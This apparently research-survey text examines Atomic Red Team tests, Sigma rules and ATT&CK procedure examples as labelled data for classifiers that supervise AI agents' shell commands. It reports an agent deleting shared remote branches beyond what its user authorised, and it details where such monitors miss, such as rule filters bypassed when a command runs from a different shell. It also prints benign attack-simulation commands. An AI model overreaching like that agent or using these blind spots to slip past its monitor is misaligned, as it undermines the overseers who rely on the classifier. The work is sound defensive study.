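# Atomic Red Team tests, Sigma rules and MITRE procedure examples as labelled data for classifying AI agent commands

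## Labelling agent commands: the task and its vocabulary

An AI agent that works on a computer does much of its work by issuing shell commands, short lines of text that list files, install software, move data or start other programs. An agent command classifier is software that reads these commands and labels them. Its input may be a single command or a session, the whole series of commands and resulting processes that belong to one task or one attack. The label may be a verdict (dangerous or ordinary) or the name of a known attacker behaviour, usually taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of such behaviours maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Three public collections already pair descriptions or examples of attacks with identifiers from that catalogue. It is not obvious whether these identifiers are good enough to use as correct answers when training or testing a classifier.

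One use for a classifier is to supervise an agent while it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long relied on asking its user for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by showing each of them one plainly dangerous command among routine prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The participants may have been careless because they had no code of their own at stake, but the approval rate in real use also suggests that asking for permission is a weak safeguard.

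The other reason is to summarise what an agent did, especially in an intrusion test, where an agent attacks a machine with permission and somebody then has to read the log. *ATLAS* (2026) sorts the commands of one such agent into categories and builds a small diagram of its strategy from them. In one scenario, the diagram showed that the agent often produced malformed commands just after looking up the machine's users. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of Anthropic's investigations into real AI-enabled attacks onto ATT&CK to find patterns across them.

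What a classifier can infer depends on the input its designers give it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. This matters because the visible command can be the least informative part of an attack. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) launched each attack script on Linux machines with a single command, which led to 24 process executions on average. They also point out that a command deleting everything in a log directory may be routine cleanup or destruction of evidence, depending on the session.

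### Naming a technique and detecting danger

Technique labelling means naming the ATT&CK technique or techniques that a command or session carries out. Danger detection means deciding whether a command is dangerous or ordinary, without naming a technique. A good answer to one doesn't give you most of the other, because a harmless command can still carry out an ATT&CK technique.

The command `whoami` prints the name of the current user account and changes nothing. It belongs under technique T1033, *System Owner/User Discovery*, which MITRE defines as an adversary's attempt to identify, among other things, the user currently logged in. Security companies also use this label. Splunk's *System User Discovery With Whoami*, a detection rule that matches the Windows version of the command when it runs with no arguments, is labelled T1033, and its description mentions harm only "if confirmed malicious".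 A similar rule, Elastic's *Whoami Process Activity*, contains exceptions for ordinary software, namely a Microsoft monitoring program and a commercial backup service. T1033 is the right label whether an intruder runs `whoami` or an AI agent runs it to find out why it cannot write to a folder, so a classifier can label the technique correctly without indicating whether the command is dangerous.

An agent's command can also be dangerous when no adversary is involved, and ATT&CK is a catalogue of what adversaries do. In one case that Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared remote server, which went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the risky operation but had wrongly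 counted an earlier remark by the user as consent. A technique identifier does not record whether the user consented, or whether a `git push` sends code to a private or a public repository.

### From tactic to procedure

ATT&CK arranges behaviour in four levels, described in MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as credential access. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as dumping credentials from the operating system (T1003). A sub-technique is a narrower variant, such as dumping them from the Linux files `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/shadow` (T1003.008). A procedure, the lowest level, is the specific way an attacker carried out the technique. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks, so a technique labeller has 706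 possible labels to choose from, not counting combinations.

One technique can serve several tactics, and one procedure can contain several techniques, so the levels do not form a tree. For example, an attacker may schedule a job (T1053) to run a program once, to survive a restart, or to gain higher privileges. ATT&CK has long listed the technique under all three goals, so knowing the technique does not always identify the tactic. MITRE's example of a procedure with several techniques is an attacker who uses PowerShell to inject code into `lsass.exe`, the Windows process that handles logins, and then reads credentials from its memory. PowerShell, process injection and credential dumping each have their own identifier.

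The catalogue also changes, normally twice a year. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced the split of one large tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) notes that Stealth has Defense Evasion's old identifier, TA0005. An old TA0005 label therefore still looks valid, although the identifier now stands for a narrower goal.

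### Why labelled commands are scarce

The main obstacle to detecting dangerous actions is that real examples are rare. Anthropic could test its classifier on 10,000 tool calls (individual actions by the agent) from its staff's everyday work, but it had only 52 real dangerous actions. The agent had to attempt each of those in a real session, and somebody then had to capture and label it.

The obstacle to labelling techniques is the expert time it takes. Lupinacci and colleagues cite the SolarWinds break-in, disclosed in December 2020, in which the attackers used more than 70 techniques. Analysts listed these techniques months after the initial compromise by comparing reports from several security companies by hand, although the victims had the raw records all along. Victims also have good reason to keep such records private, because command lines contain passwords and access tokens, and the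 log of a break-in shows which defences failed.

Public collections already labelled with technique identifiers look attractive by comparison, because they are free and other researchers can repeat the experiment. Atomic Red Team is an open-source library of short scripted attack actions, each filed under an ATT&CK technique. Sigma is a crowdsourced set of detection rules in a vendor-neutral format, most of them tagged with techniques. ATT&CK's own procedure examples are sentences describing how a named group or malicious program used a technique. People wrote all three to describe attacks, and the collections contain few examples of ordinary work to compare with the attacks.

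### Terms for data and scores

Ground truth is the set of labels that an experimenter treats as correct. With 1,000 labelled commands, the experimenter might train the classifier on 800 (the training set) and hold back the other 200 to test it (the test set). If the classifier's answer matches the ground truth on 150 of those 200, its accuracy is 75%.

Label noise means wrong or inconsistent labels. If 20 of the 200 test labels are wrong, a flawless classifier scores 90%, and a worse one that has learned to reproduce the same errors can score higher. Elastic's rule *System Owner/User Discovery Linux* matches six commands, including `whoami`, `id` and `groups`, and carries labels for both user discovery (T1033) and permission-group discovery (T1069). Both labels suit `id`, which prints the user and the user's groups. But on Linux `whoami` prints only a username, so copying the rule's labels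 onto every command it matches would wrongly label `whoami` as permission-group discovery. Labels can also be inconsistent without any of them being wrong. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared how different vendors label rules for the same threats and called the results "equally-valid but inconsistent".

Leakage is information in the data that lets a classifier get the label right without recognising the behaviour. The standard tool for running Atomic Red Team tests can put the technique identifier into the command line, and Lupinacci and colleagues replaced those identifiers with placeholders before showing the commands to any model. If 60 of 200 test commands had kept their identifiers, a program that copied them out would have scored 30%. Labels can also leak through a language model's training data, which may include the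 public collection of tests. Masking the identifiers does not rule this out, as Lupinacci and colleagues acknowledge for tests unchanged since earlier releases.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets in use. Test data that differ from the data met in use cause the same problem. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of a system, but 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions. The comparison is rough because the synthetic set contained only one kind of danger, and nine misses in 52 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. Still, Anthropic itself warns that a 7% miss rate on a later set of artificial attacks is not the miss rate on real traffic. Shift can also produce false alarms. The security company Sophos found AI agents on Windows machines triggering its behavioural detection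 rules with activity it did not regard as malicious.

The detection rate is the share of dangerous commands that a classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary commands that it flags wrongly. Anthropic's figures are a detection rate of 83% on the real dangerous actions and a false-positive rate of 0.4% on everyday traffic. Precision, the share of flagged commands that are actually dangerous, also depends on how common dangerous commands are. If 12 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, a classifier with those rates flags about 10 of the 12 and about 40 harmless commands, so its precision is about 20%.

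The F1 score combines precision with the detection rate (which most papers call recall) in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example this gives 0.32. On a test set of 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 ordinary commands, the same classifier, with the same two rates, would catch about 830 of the dangerous commands and wrongly flag 4 of the ordinary ones, and its F1 would rise to 0.91. An F1 score for danger detection therefore means little unless the reader knows the proportion of dangerous commands in the test set. In technique labelling, researchers often compute F1 for each technique and average the scores, which gives a technique with two test examples as much weight as one with two hundred.

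Hit rate at 5, or HR@5, suits technique labelling, where several answers may be plausible. The classifier returns a ranked list, and the score is the percentage of cases in which the correct label is among the first five guesses. With *N* cases, and with rank*ᵢ* as the position of the correct label in case *i*:

HR@5 = (100 / *N*) × (number of cases with rank*ᵢ* ≤ 5)

If the correct technique is in the top five for 130 of 200 sessions, HR@5 is 65%, even if it came first in only 80 of them. Lupinacci and colleagues justify this leniency by pointing out that, for example, downloading a tool from an external system (T1105) and exfiltrating data (T1048) often use similar network programs. But if five common techniques account for 30% of the test labels, a program that returns those five for every session scores 30% without using the session's contents.

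### What counts as ground truth

A technique identifier from a public collection must meet three requirements to serve as ground truth for agent commands. First, it must be correct for the command or session it is attached to. A label that fits the rule or page it came from may still be wrong for that command or session.

The ground truth must also be complete enough to score against. If it lists only credential dumping for the `lsass.exe` attack, a classifier that correctly predicts "PowerShell" and "process injection" gets no credit for either. For danger detection, the ground truth must also label ordinary commands, because nobody can calculate a false-positive rate without them.

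The labelled data must also resemble the data the classifier will encounter in use. *Attack lifecycle extraction and mapping from CTF writeups* sets a similar standard for ATT&CK datasets, which should have representative coverage, manually validated labels, and classes that are either balanced or corrected for imbalance. Balanced classes help a classifier learn, but a balanced test set doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise in practice. Data can also be correctly labelled without resembling the data in use. For example, a public recording in Splunk's *Whoami Priv* captures a `whoami` query about account privileges, correctly labelled T1033. But it comes from a simulated attack on a Windows machine in December 2023, a very different setting from an agent trying to repair a broken build on a Linux server.

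## Atomic Red Team tests as labelled commands

The security company Red Canary started Atomic Red Team. Hagen's *Explore the new Atomic Red Team website* dates its public release to 2017, and the library has since grown through contributions from the wider security community. Its main purpose, according to Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* (2024), is to check whether a company's monitoring produces records that help identify an attacker's behaviour.

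In *Red Canary Introduces Atomic Red Team, a New Testing Framework for Defenders*, Smith describes how security teams are meant to use the tests. A team runs a small, benign imitation of an attack, checks what its monitoring recorded, and writes a detection rule if nothing raised an alert. Smith's example uses `regsvr32.exe`, a standard Windows program that attackers can misuse to run scripts. A rule that fires on every use of the program produces too many false alarms, while one that fires only on the exact options in the test misses an attacker who changes one of them. A classifier trained on the library can also be too broad or too narrow, because the library contains a few fixed examples of each technique and no ordinary uses of the same programs.

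According to Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026), the library's maintainers have been adding a server that connects the tests to AI models. An agent using this server may run library commands word for word, and a classifier trained on the library could then recognise them from memory.

### The fields of a test file

Each technique or sub-technique in the library has its own directory, with all its tests in one YAML file. YAML is a text format made up of named fields. *Introducing the Next Chapter of Atomic Red Team* (Beyer, Smith and Haag) divides a test into metadata, such as its name and operating systems, and a definition of how to run it.

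One example is the fifth of the eleven tests in the library's file for sub-technique *T1087.001*, *Account Discovery: Local Account*. The test checks whether any user account has ever logged in remotely, and its only change to the machine is writing one temporary file.

The label is the **technique identifier**, T1087.001, which appears once at the top of the file and applies to all eleven tests. Atomic Red Team's format specification allows only one identifier in this field, so an author whose test carries out two techniques has nowhere to record the second. Each test also has its own name, a free-text description and a long random identifier. The project's software adds the random identifier, which helps track the test from one release to the next.

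The **platforms** field contains "Linux". Red Canary defines the platform as the system a test runs against, but authors don't always follow this definition. The eleventh test in the file retrieves the accounts from an ESXi server (a machine that hosts virtual machines), but its platforms field contains only "Windows", the system that sends the request.

The **input arguments** are values that the user may change. The example has one, `output_file`, with the default value `/tmp/T1087.001.txt`. In the command, the placeholder `#{output_file}` stands for this value.

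The **prerequisites** must be in place before the test can run. Each has one command that checks for it and another that supplies it. Here the first command looks for the program `lastlog`, and the second tries to install the package that contains it.

The **executor** is the program that runs the commands, in this case the Linux shell `sh`. Other tests use PowerShell or the Windows command prompt. A few have the executor "manual", where a person follows written steps such as clicking a button in a browser. Manual tests contain no commands, so they are left out of a command dataset. The executor section also has a flag for tests that need administrator rights. The second test in the file, which reads the list of users allowed to act as administrator, has this flag, and the fifth doesn't. Neither this flag nor any other field in the format measures how dangerous a test is.

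The **command** itself has three lines:

```
[ "$(uname)" = 'FreeBSD' ] && cmd="lastlogin" || cmd="lastlog"
$cmd > #{output_file}
cat #{output_file}
```

The first line picks the right program for the operating system. The second runs it to list accounts with their most recent logins and saves the result to a file. The third prints the file. A **cleanup** command, `rm -f #{output_file}`, deletes the file afterwards.

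### From a test to labelled examples

The first step is to fill in the arguments, as Atomic Red Team's *Getting started* instructs anyone who runs a test by hand. An agent's command would never contain `#{output_file}`, so a classifier should not learn from text that does. The default value is a poor choice, because it turns the third line into `cat /tmp/T1087.001.txt`, which contains the label. A neutral path such as `/tmp/logins.txt` avoids this. The experimenter can also generate many versions of the test with different paths, but these add no new behaviour.

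The second step is to decide what to do with the setup and cleanup lines. The simplest choice is to drop them, because installing a package or deleting a temporary file isn't account discovery. In some tests the setup does the opposite of what the label means. Atomic Red Team's *Contributing*, the project's guide for authors, includes a test of tampering with CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log for cloud accounts. The test's prerequisites create a log, and its attack commands then alter, stop and delete it. If the setup lines were given the test's label, creating an audit log would be labelled as tampering.

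The discarded lines would be a poor sample of ordinary commands, which the library otherwise lacks, because authors write them in a house style. According to the guide, cleanup commands should be able to run repeatedly without errors, and one suggested way to achieve this is to discard error messages. Authors are also expected to download outside tools into a folder named `ExternalPayloads`. A classifier trained on these lines could learn to recognise these habits instead of ordinary work.

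The third step is to choose between labelling each line and labelling the whole test. Labelling each line gives three examples from the fifth test, but the second line can't be interpreted without the first, which sets the variable `cmd`. The third line only prints a file. Recognising it as account discovery requires knowing what the file contains, and a classifier that receives the line alone lacks that information.

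Other tests in the file lead to worse errors. The eighth runs several Windows commands, including `net user`, which lists accounts, and `cmdkey.exe /list`, which lists saved credentials. The eleventh uses `plink.exe`, a program for logging in to other machines, to reach the ESXi server. Its setup first creates a folder and downloads `plink.exe` into it. A script that splits the test into lines and copies the label onto each one would teach a classifier that creating a folder is account discovery.

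| Command (shortened) | Role in its test | Does T1087.001 fit the command alone? |
|---|---|---|
| `lastlog` | Attack, test 5 | Yes, it lists accounts and their last logins |
| `cat /tmp/logins.txt` | Attack, test 5 | No, it prints a file of unknown content |
| `rm -f /tmp/logins.txt` | Cleanup, test 5 | No, it deletes a file |
| `sudo apt-get install login` | Setup, test 5 | No, it installs a standard package |
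| `cmdkey.exe /list` | Attack, test 8 | No, it lists saved credentials |
| `New-Item -Type Directory ...` | Setup, test 11 | No, it creates a folder |
| `Invoke-WebRequest ... plink.exe` | Setup, test 11 | No, it downloads a tool |

Labelling the whole test is therefore safer. Lupinacci and colleagues do this in their Linux experiment, where each test is one session with one correct technique and two to thirty actions. Labelling whole tests produces a smaller dataset that doesn't suit a classifier that judges one command at a time. For such a classifier, an experimenter can still use tests whose attack is a single command, such as the tenth in the file, which runs only `query user`.

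### Leakage from identifiers and near copies

The project's conventions put technique identifiers into the commands. The guide asks authors to include the technique number in the names of output files. For example, the first test on a web page for *T1087.001*, which displays the tests with their default values filled in, writes its results to `/tmp/T1087.001.txt`. Library paths also put identifiers into commands. One prerequisite on the page for *T1082*, *System Information Discovery*, looks for a script in a folder named `T1082` and downloads it from a web address that also contains the identifier.

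The remedy is to mask the identifiers. A short search pattern can find every "T" followed by four digits, with or without a dot and three more digits, so that it can be replaced with a neutral word. Lupinacci and colleagues also mask path arguments that could unfairly help the model. Their sample placeholder, `TXXXX.XXX`, keeps the shape of the original identifier, so a model could infer that the answer is a sub-technique. Using the same placeholder for techniques and sub-techniques would remove this small clue.

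Masking the identifiers still leaves traces of the library, such as `PathToAtomicsFolder`, `ExternalPayloads` and the default server name `atomic.local`. These strings reveal that the command is a test, though not which technique it tests. If all the dangerous examples come from Atomic Red Team and all the ordinary ones from developers' machines, a danger detector could score well just by looking for the word "atomic". Replacing these strings with the kinds of paths and server names that appear in the ordinary data makes this shortcut harder to use.

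Near copies are the other source of leakage. The first three tests in the T1087.001 file all read a system file about user accounts, save the result to the same output file, then print and delete that file. The first and third both read `/etc/passwd`. If the first test is in the training set and the third is in the test set, a classifier can label the third correctly by memorizing the first.

If a random split puts 80% of the tests in the training set, a test with two near copies has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of them there. Near copies therefore need to be on the same side of the split.

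Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent near copies from appearing in both the training and test data. For *The Power of Words*, Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024) collected 1,127 PowerShell commands from Atomic Red Team, two other attack-simulation tools and several security websites. They paired each command with an English description to train models that write attack commands from such descriptions. All but six of the commands are unique, so removing duplicates would have changed almost nothing. They split the data at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, so near copies of training commands could end up in the test set.

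One of their printed examples may show the result. The description is of a command that starts a program called DirLister, waits four seconds and stops it. The reference answer instead starts WebBrowserPassView, a program that displays passwords saved in a browser, and so does the model's answer. That name isn't in the description, so the model may have reproduced a similar command from its training data, although the mismatch could also be a printing error.

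For danger detection, a simple rule is to keep all tests from one file on the same side of the split. For technique labelling, this rule would leave a classifier tested on T1087.001 with no training examples of that label from the library, because all tests for it are in one file. One solution is to group the tests by similarity, so that tests 1 to 3 stay together but test 7, which uses different commands on macOS, can go to the other side. Another is to predict only the parent technique, T1087, and take training examples from the files for its other sub-techniques. Neither is needed if the library is used only for testing. Lupinacci and colleagues used it this way, giving instructions to existing language models.

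### Written commands and recorded runs

An experimenter can take the commands from the file as written, or run the tests and record what happens on the machine. The two methods give different data. On Linux, a log of the programs started by the fifth test would contain the shell, `uname`, `lastlog` and `cat`. It would not contain the FreeBSD program `lastlogin`, which is in the written command but does not run on Linux. The logged `lastlog` command would also lack the instruction to save the output to a file, because the shell handles it.

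Recording is most useful when the written command doesn't show the attack. Some tests download a script and pass it straight to a shell, so the file contains only the download command, while the log contains the steps the script carried out. The logs also contain a large amount of irrelevant material. Lupinacci and colleagues collected more than 62,000 lines of raw log per test on average, and found the relevant part by locating the shell that started the session and following all the programs descended from it. Runs can also fail, as 181 of their 347 did, and a failed run keeps its label even if the log contains only part of the intended behaviour.

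Splunk publishes recordings of simulated attacks, including many atomic tests, so that others can develop and test detection rules without running the attacks themselves. The labels on these recordings are coarse. Splunk's *Atomic Red Team* recording for *Remote System Discovery* (T1018), from December 2020, puts nine tests into a single log from Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records program starts and other activity on Windows. The whole log has one identifier, so a user who wants nine separate examples has to work out where each test begins and ends. The accompanying notes list the return value of every test as "unclear", so they don't show whether the tests worked.

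Splunk's recording for T1069.001, *Local Groups*, mixes atomic tests with manual actions. The label for the manual actions comes from whoever made the recording, not from the author of an atomic test. Unlike the atomic test format, Splunk's index of recordings allows several identifiers for one recording. The recording of the React2Shell attack has five.

The better choice depends on the classifier's input. A classifier that approves or blocks commands before they run, like the one in Claude Code, receives them as written. Software that reconstructs an intrusion afterwards usually has only the logs, so it should be trained on recordings.

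### What the label means

According to the project's guide, a contributor adds a test to the file in a technique's directory, which labels the test with that technique. After the contributor submits the change, automated checks run and then a maintainer reviews the test. The guide doesn't mention a second person who labels the test without knowing the contributor's choice. The label therefore means that the contributor wrote the test to exercise that technique and that a maintainer accepted it.

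This is good evidence that the technique is one reasonable answer for the whole test, but not that other answers are wrong. The tenth test in the T1087.001 file runs `query user`, which lists the users logged in to a Windows machine. A test in the T1033 file, for *System Owner/User Discovery*, runs `quser`, a shorter name for the same command. That T1033 test also runs a command that lists all user accounts, which would suit T1087.001 at least as well. A classifier that answered T1033 for `query user` would be marked wrong, even though its answer fits MITRE's definition.

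Some labels are doubtful even when applied to the whole test. The fourth test in the T1087.001 file looks up the current user's name and lists the files that user has open. Attackers may well want that information, but it isn't a list of accounts.

The descriptions in the library are little help in such cases. Liguori and colleagues observed that commands from Atomic Red Team often came with the name of the technique instead of an explanation of what the command does, and they expanded descriptions that lacked detail. For example, the test that contains `quser` is named "System Owner/User Discovery", which is also the name of the technique. Such a description can't confirm the label because it only repeats it, and it would leak the answer if the experimenter included it in the classifier's input.

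A test's label does not mean that the test is dangerous, and Smith intended the tests to be benign. If an experimenter marks every atomic test as dangerous, the classifier learns to flag harmless commands such as `lastlog`.

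## Sigma rules and procedure examples as sources of labels

An atomic test contains the commands that its label describes. A Sigma rule contains only the conditions under which a log record should raise an alert, and a procedure example is a sentence about an attack. Sigma rules and procedure examples both have ATT&CK identifiers, but an experimenter who wants labelled commands has to get most of the commands elsewhere.

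Log-search products have different query languages, so an analyst writes a Sigma rule once, as a YAML file, and a converter translates it for Splunk, Microsoft Sentinel or another product. SigmaHQ maintains the main public collection, with more than 3,000 peer-reviewed rules. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) used 3,635 SigmaHQ rules to train a model that drafts new ones. The set included 3,072 generic rules for a kind of behaviour and 433 rules for specific current threats. The other 130 were threat-hunting rules, which are deliberately broad and therefore the least suitable for labelling.

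### One rule, field by field

Roth's *Whoami.EXE Execution Anomaly* (2021) is a short rule that looks for `whoami` on Windows when an unusual program has started it.

The log source is the category `process_creation` on the product `windows`, meaning the records a Windows machine makes when programs start. These fields don't specify which log to use. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024), part of the manual for a forensic tool, notes that such records can come from Sysmon, the Windows security log or a commercial security product.

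The rule's one selection matches if either the program's path ends in `\whoami.exe` or the field `OriginalFileName` contains `whoami.exe`. That field holds the name the developer built into the file, so it identifies the program even if an attacker has renamed the file. Sysmon records the field but the Windows security log doesn't, so the choice of log can change which events match.

Four filters then remove events. One lists parent programs (the programs that start others) from which Roth expects `whoami` to run: the Windows command prompt and three PowerShell programs. Another excludes a Microsoft monitoring agent. The remaining two exclude events whose parent is missing or blank. The condition joins the pieces:

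```
selection and not 1 of filter_main_* and not 1 of filter_optional_*
```

An event matches if it fits the selection and none of the filters.

The severity level is "medium". According to SIEM Rules' *writing sigma rules*, this field has five possible values and describes how critical a triggered rule is. It is the closest thing in the format to a danger label, but it ranks alerts for an analyst and doesn't classify individual events. The false-positive notes mention administrators' activity, scripts and monitoring. They are free text, so a program can't use them to tell which matching events are harmless.

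### What the tags can express

Each tag consists of a prefix naming a vocabulary, a dot, and a term from that vocabulary. Roth's rule has `attack.discovery` for the tactic, `attack.t1033` for the technique, and `car.2016-03-001` for an entry in MITRE's Cyber Analytics Repository, a separate collection of detection methods. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how filters accumulate in Sigma rules, describes the format of the ATT&CK tags. Tactics are in lower case with hyphens. Techniques are written as "t" followed by four digits, and sub-techniques add three more digits. Tags for malicious software use "s", and tags for groups use "g". Other prefixes include `cve.`, for published vulnerabilities.

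A rule can have several tactics and techniques. For example, Roth and Kheirkhabarov's *Whoami.EXE Execution From Privileged Process* (2022) has two tactics, privilege escalation and discovery, but only one technique, T1033. The tags form a flat list, so an author can't record which technique belongs to which tactic or to which part of the condition. Copying all of a rule's tags onto every match can therefore mislabel commands, as with Elastic's rule for `whoami` and `id`.

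Many tags are also imprecise. *The Exclusion Ratchet* examined 3,110 rules and found 348 with a tactic but no technique, and another 1,058 with only parent techniques where sub-techniques exist. These rules, 45% of the total, can still provide labels for tactics or parent techniques, but they can't show whether a classifier chose the right sub-technique.

The rule's author chooses the tags. Virkud and colleagues describe this kind of labelling as a matter of individual judgement, so authors may disagree. Tags also change when ATT&CK does. On 29 April 2026, SigmaHQ updated its rules at once to the ATT&CK version that split up Defense Evasion. A dataset from March and one from May can therefore have different tactic labels for the same rule, so the experimenter should record which release the labels came from.

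### A rule is a test, not an example

A Sigma rule is a test that software applies to events. Roth's rule contains the name of a program and conditions on what started it, but no command line. Its tag gives the technique Roth had in mind for events that match the rule.

Two rules with the same tag show the difference. Roth's *Whoami Utility Execution* (2018) has the same selection and tags as the later rule, but it has no filters and its level is "low". The table applies both rules to six invented Windows events.

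| Event | 2018 rule, no filters | 2021 rule, with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Word starts `whoami.exe` | Match | Match |
| Word starts a renamed copy, logged by Sysmon | Match | Match |
| Word starts a renamed copy, logged only in the Windows security log | No match | No match |
| PowerShell starts `whoami.exe` | Match | No match |
| An unrecorded parent starts `whoami.exe` | Match | No match |
| PowerShell starts `quser.exe` | No match | No match |

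T1033 is a reasonable label for all six, but the unfiltered rule matches only four and the filtered rule two. The filters cause particular trouble with AI agents, which usually run commands through a shell, because the same harmless `whoami` can get a different label depending on the shell. The 2021 rule doesn't match the command when an agent runs it from PowerShell, but does when the agent uses Git Bash, a Unix-style shell for Windows, because `bash.exe` isn't on the list of expected parent processes.

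An experimenter can get data from a Sigma rule by running it over logs and labelling the matches, by making events that satisfy it, or by giving its text to a language model.

### Labelling the events that match

VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, applies Sigma rules on a large scale. According to VirusTotal's *Sigma rules*, its report on a file lists the community rules that matched, their severity and the matching events. An experimenter with similar data could label many real events, without anyone labelling them individually, by copying each rule's technique tags onto the events it matched.

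Some matches will be ordinary activity, such as an administrator running `whoami`. Their technique labels are still correct, but a danger-detection dataset that treats every match as an attack would mislabel them. Other matches have the wrong technique label too. For example, a rule that looks for the word "whoami" anywhere in a command line also matches a search for that word in a manual.

One general reason for such errors is that authors base a rule on a few known cases, and the rule then applies to cases they haven't seen. *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (2020), a machine-learning paper whose experiments include spam detection, describes how people tend to generalise too far when they write labelling rules. It proposes pairing each rule with examples on which it fired correctly and training on both. Roth's 2021 rule links to a malware analysis, a video and an alert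 about a keylogger, but an experimenter would still have to extract the original events to use as examples.

The opposite error occurs when no rule matches an attack. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that rule-based labelling can cover only attacks that somebody has written a rule for, so new techniques and variants go unlabelled. Even when a suitable rule exists, a filter may exclude the event or the log may lack a necessary field. Sigma's ordinary detection rules also test events one at a time (RSigma, *Core Concepts*), but some attacks are recognisable only from several commands together. Lin, Guo and Chen (2024), in *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model*, give the example of a command that downloads a file and names it `python`, followed by the command `python`, each of which looks fairly innocent alone.

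A failed match shows only that an event didn't satisfy any of the available rules. To verify that an unmatched event is benign, somebody would have to check what the command did and why.

Suppose a log has 10,000 commands, of which 12 are dangerous, and the rules match 6 of those and 40 harmless ones. If the experimenter labels the remaining 9,954 as benign, 99.94% of these labels are correct. But the 6 mislabelled commands are half of the dangerous ones, and a classifier trained on these labels learns to classify them as benign.

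Scoring against the same labels is also misleading. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 12 dangerous commands. The 46 commands that the rules matched include only 6 of these, so the classifier's measured precision would be 50% and its detection rate 13%. A program that copied the rules would score 100% on both. Training rewards the same copying, so a classifier with enough capacity may learn to reproduce the rules, including their filters and mistakes.

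A classifier can improve somewhat on the system that labelled its training data. Lin and colleagues trained one on 30 million command lines from about 100,000 cloud machines, with labels from a commercial intrusion detector. They set it to catch nearly everything the detector had caught. Of the commands that only the classifier flagged, 83% were real intrusions. Its precision over all flagged commands was 99.4%, but this mostly reflects agreement with the detector. If every intrusion the detector reported was real, only about 4% of the classifier's alerts were additional ones. Neither figure measures how many intrusions both systems missed.

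Lin and colleagues also tried a method that compares each new command with similar ones in the training data. In the standard version, similar commands with benign labels count as evidence that the new command is benign. Because the detector might have missed an attack, Lin and colleagues ignored the benign labels and measured only the similarity to known malicious commands, which clearly improved the results. Anyone who trains on Sigma matches could likewise treat unmatched events as unlabelled.

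### Making events that satisfy a rule

If no suitable logs are available, an experimenter can write an event that passes the test. *Detect Whoami in 60 seconds*, a tutorial for the log database LynxDB, does this with a rule that looks for "whoami" in the command line. Its invented event gives the program as `cmd.exe` and the command line as `cmd.exe /c whoami`. The event matches the tutorial's rule but neither of Roth's two rules, which check the name of the program that started. On a real machine, the command would normally produce a second event for `whoami.exe`.

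Events made this way always match the rule, so a match provides no evidence that the label is correct. The command `cmd.exe /c echo whoami` would also match the tutorial's rule, although it only prints the word. A language model can generate hundreds of variations, but they will differ only in details the rule leaves open, so the data will contain no attacks outside the rule. The model must also invent realistic values for fields the rule doesn't mention. AMIDES, the system in *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023), avoids inventing whole events by training on the search strings in the rules.

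A better approach is to run a real attack command and see whether the rule fires. SigmaHQ's list of related projects includes AttackRuleMap, which matches Atomic Red Team tests with the Sigma rules that detect them. Each match gives an experimenter actual commands and two technique labels to compare, one from the test and one from the rule.

### Giving the rule text to a language model

In *CyberPal.AI*, Levi, Alluouche and colleagues (2024) turned more than 3,000 Sigma rules into 9,329 instructions for training a family of language models specialised in security. Each instruction pairs a question or task with an example answer. Some ask for a step-by-step explanation of how a rule detects an attack. Others ask which type of attack a set of indicators points to, or ask for a complete rule.

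An existing language model, the "teacher", wrote the explanations from the relevant fields of each rule, and an evaluator model checked them. Levi and colleagues later used language models to add new material to several of their other sources, but not to generate new Sigma rules, because models have trouble writing accurate rules in uncommon formats.

The same project shows how this approach can hide a labelling error. Levi and colleagues also used 400 rules from QRadar, IBM's log-monitoring product, that already had ATT&CK labels. They gave the teacher each rule with its label and asked it to explain the connection. If the label is wrong, a capable model may still justify it convincingly, and the evaluator has to catch the error. In their printed example, the rule's name contains the correct tactic, "Command and Control", so a model can answer correctly by copying the phrase.

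Davaslioglu and Kompella generated 7,663 examples by filling templates from the rules' own fields, without a language model. Their ATT&CK questions require naming techniques based on the rule's tags and detection logic, so any question that includes the tags also contains the answer. To avoid leakage, they put all examples from one rule on the same side of the split, but they acknowledge that close variants of a rule can still end up on different sides. Roth's two `whoami` rules, which have identical selections and tags, are such variants.

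The best model scored 8.17 at writing rules, compared with 4.61 for the same model without the extra training. The 188 test prompts supplied much of the necessary information, including any ATT&CK tags and parts of the detection logic. The result therefore shows that the model learned to write Sigma rules from partial specifications. The task included no commands, so the result is not evidence that the model can label them.

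### Procedure examples

ATT&CK's procedure examples come mainly from public reports about attacks. MITRE's staff and outside contributors write a sentence summarising what a group or malicious program did, file it under a technique and cite the report. The evidence for a label is therefore usually someone else's report, not a log.

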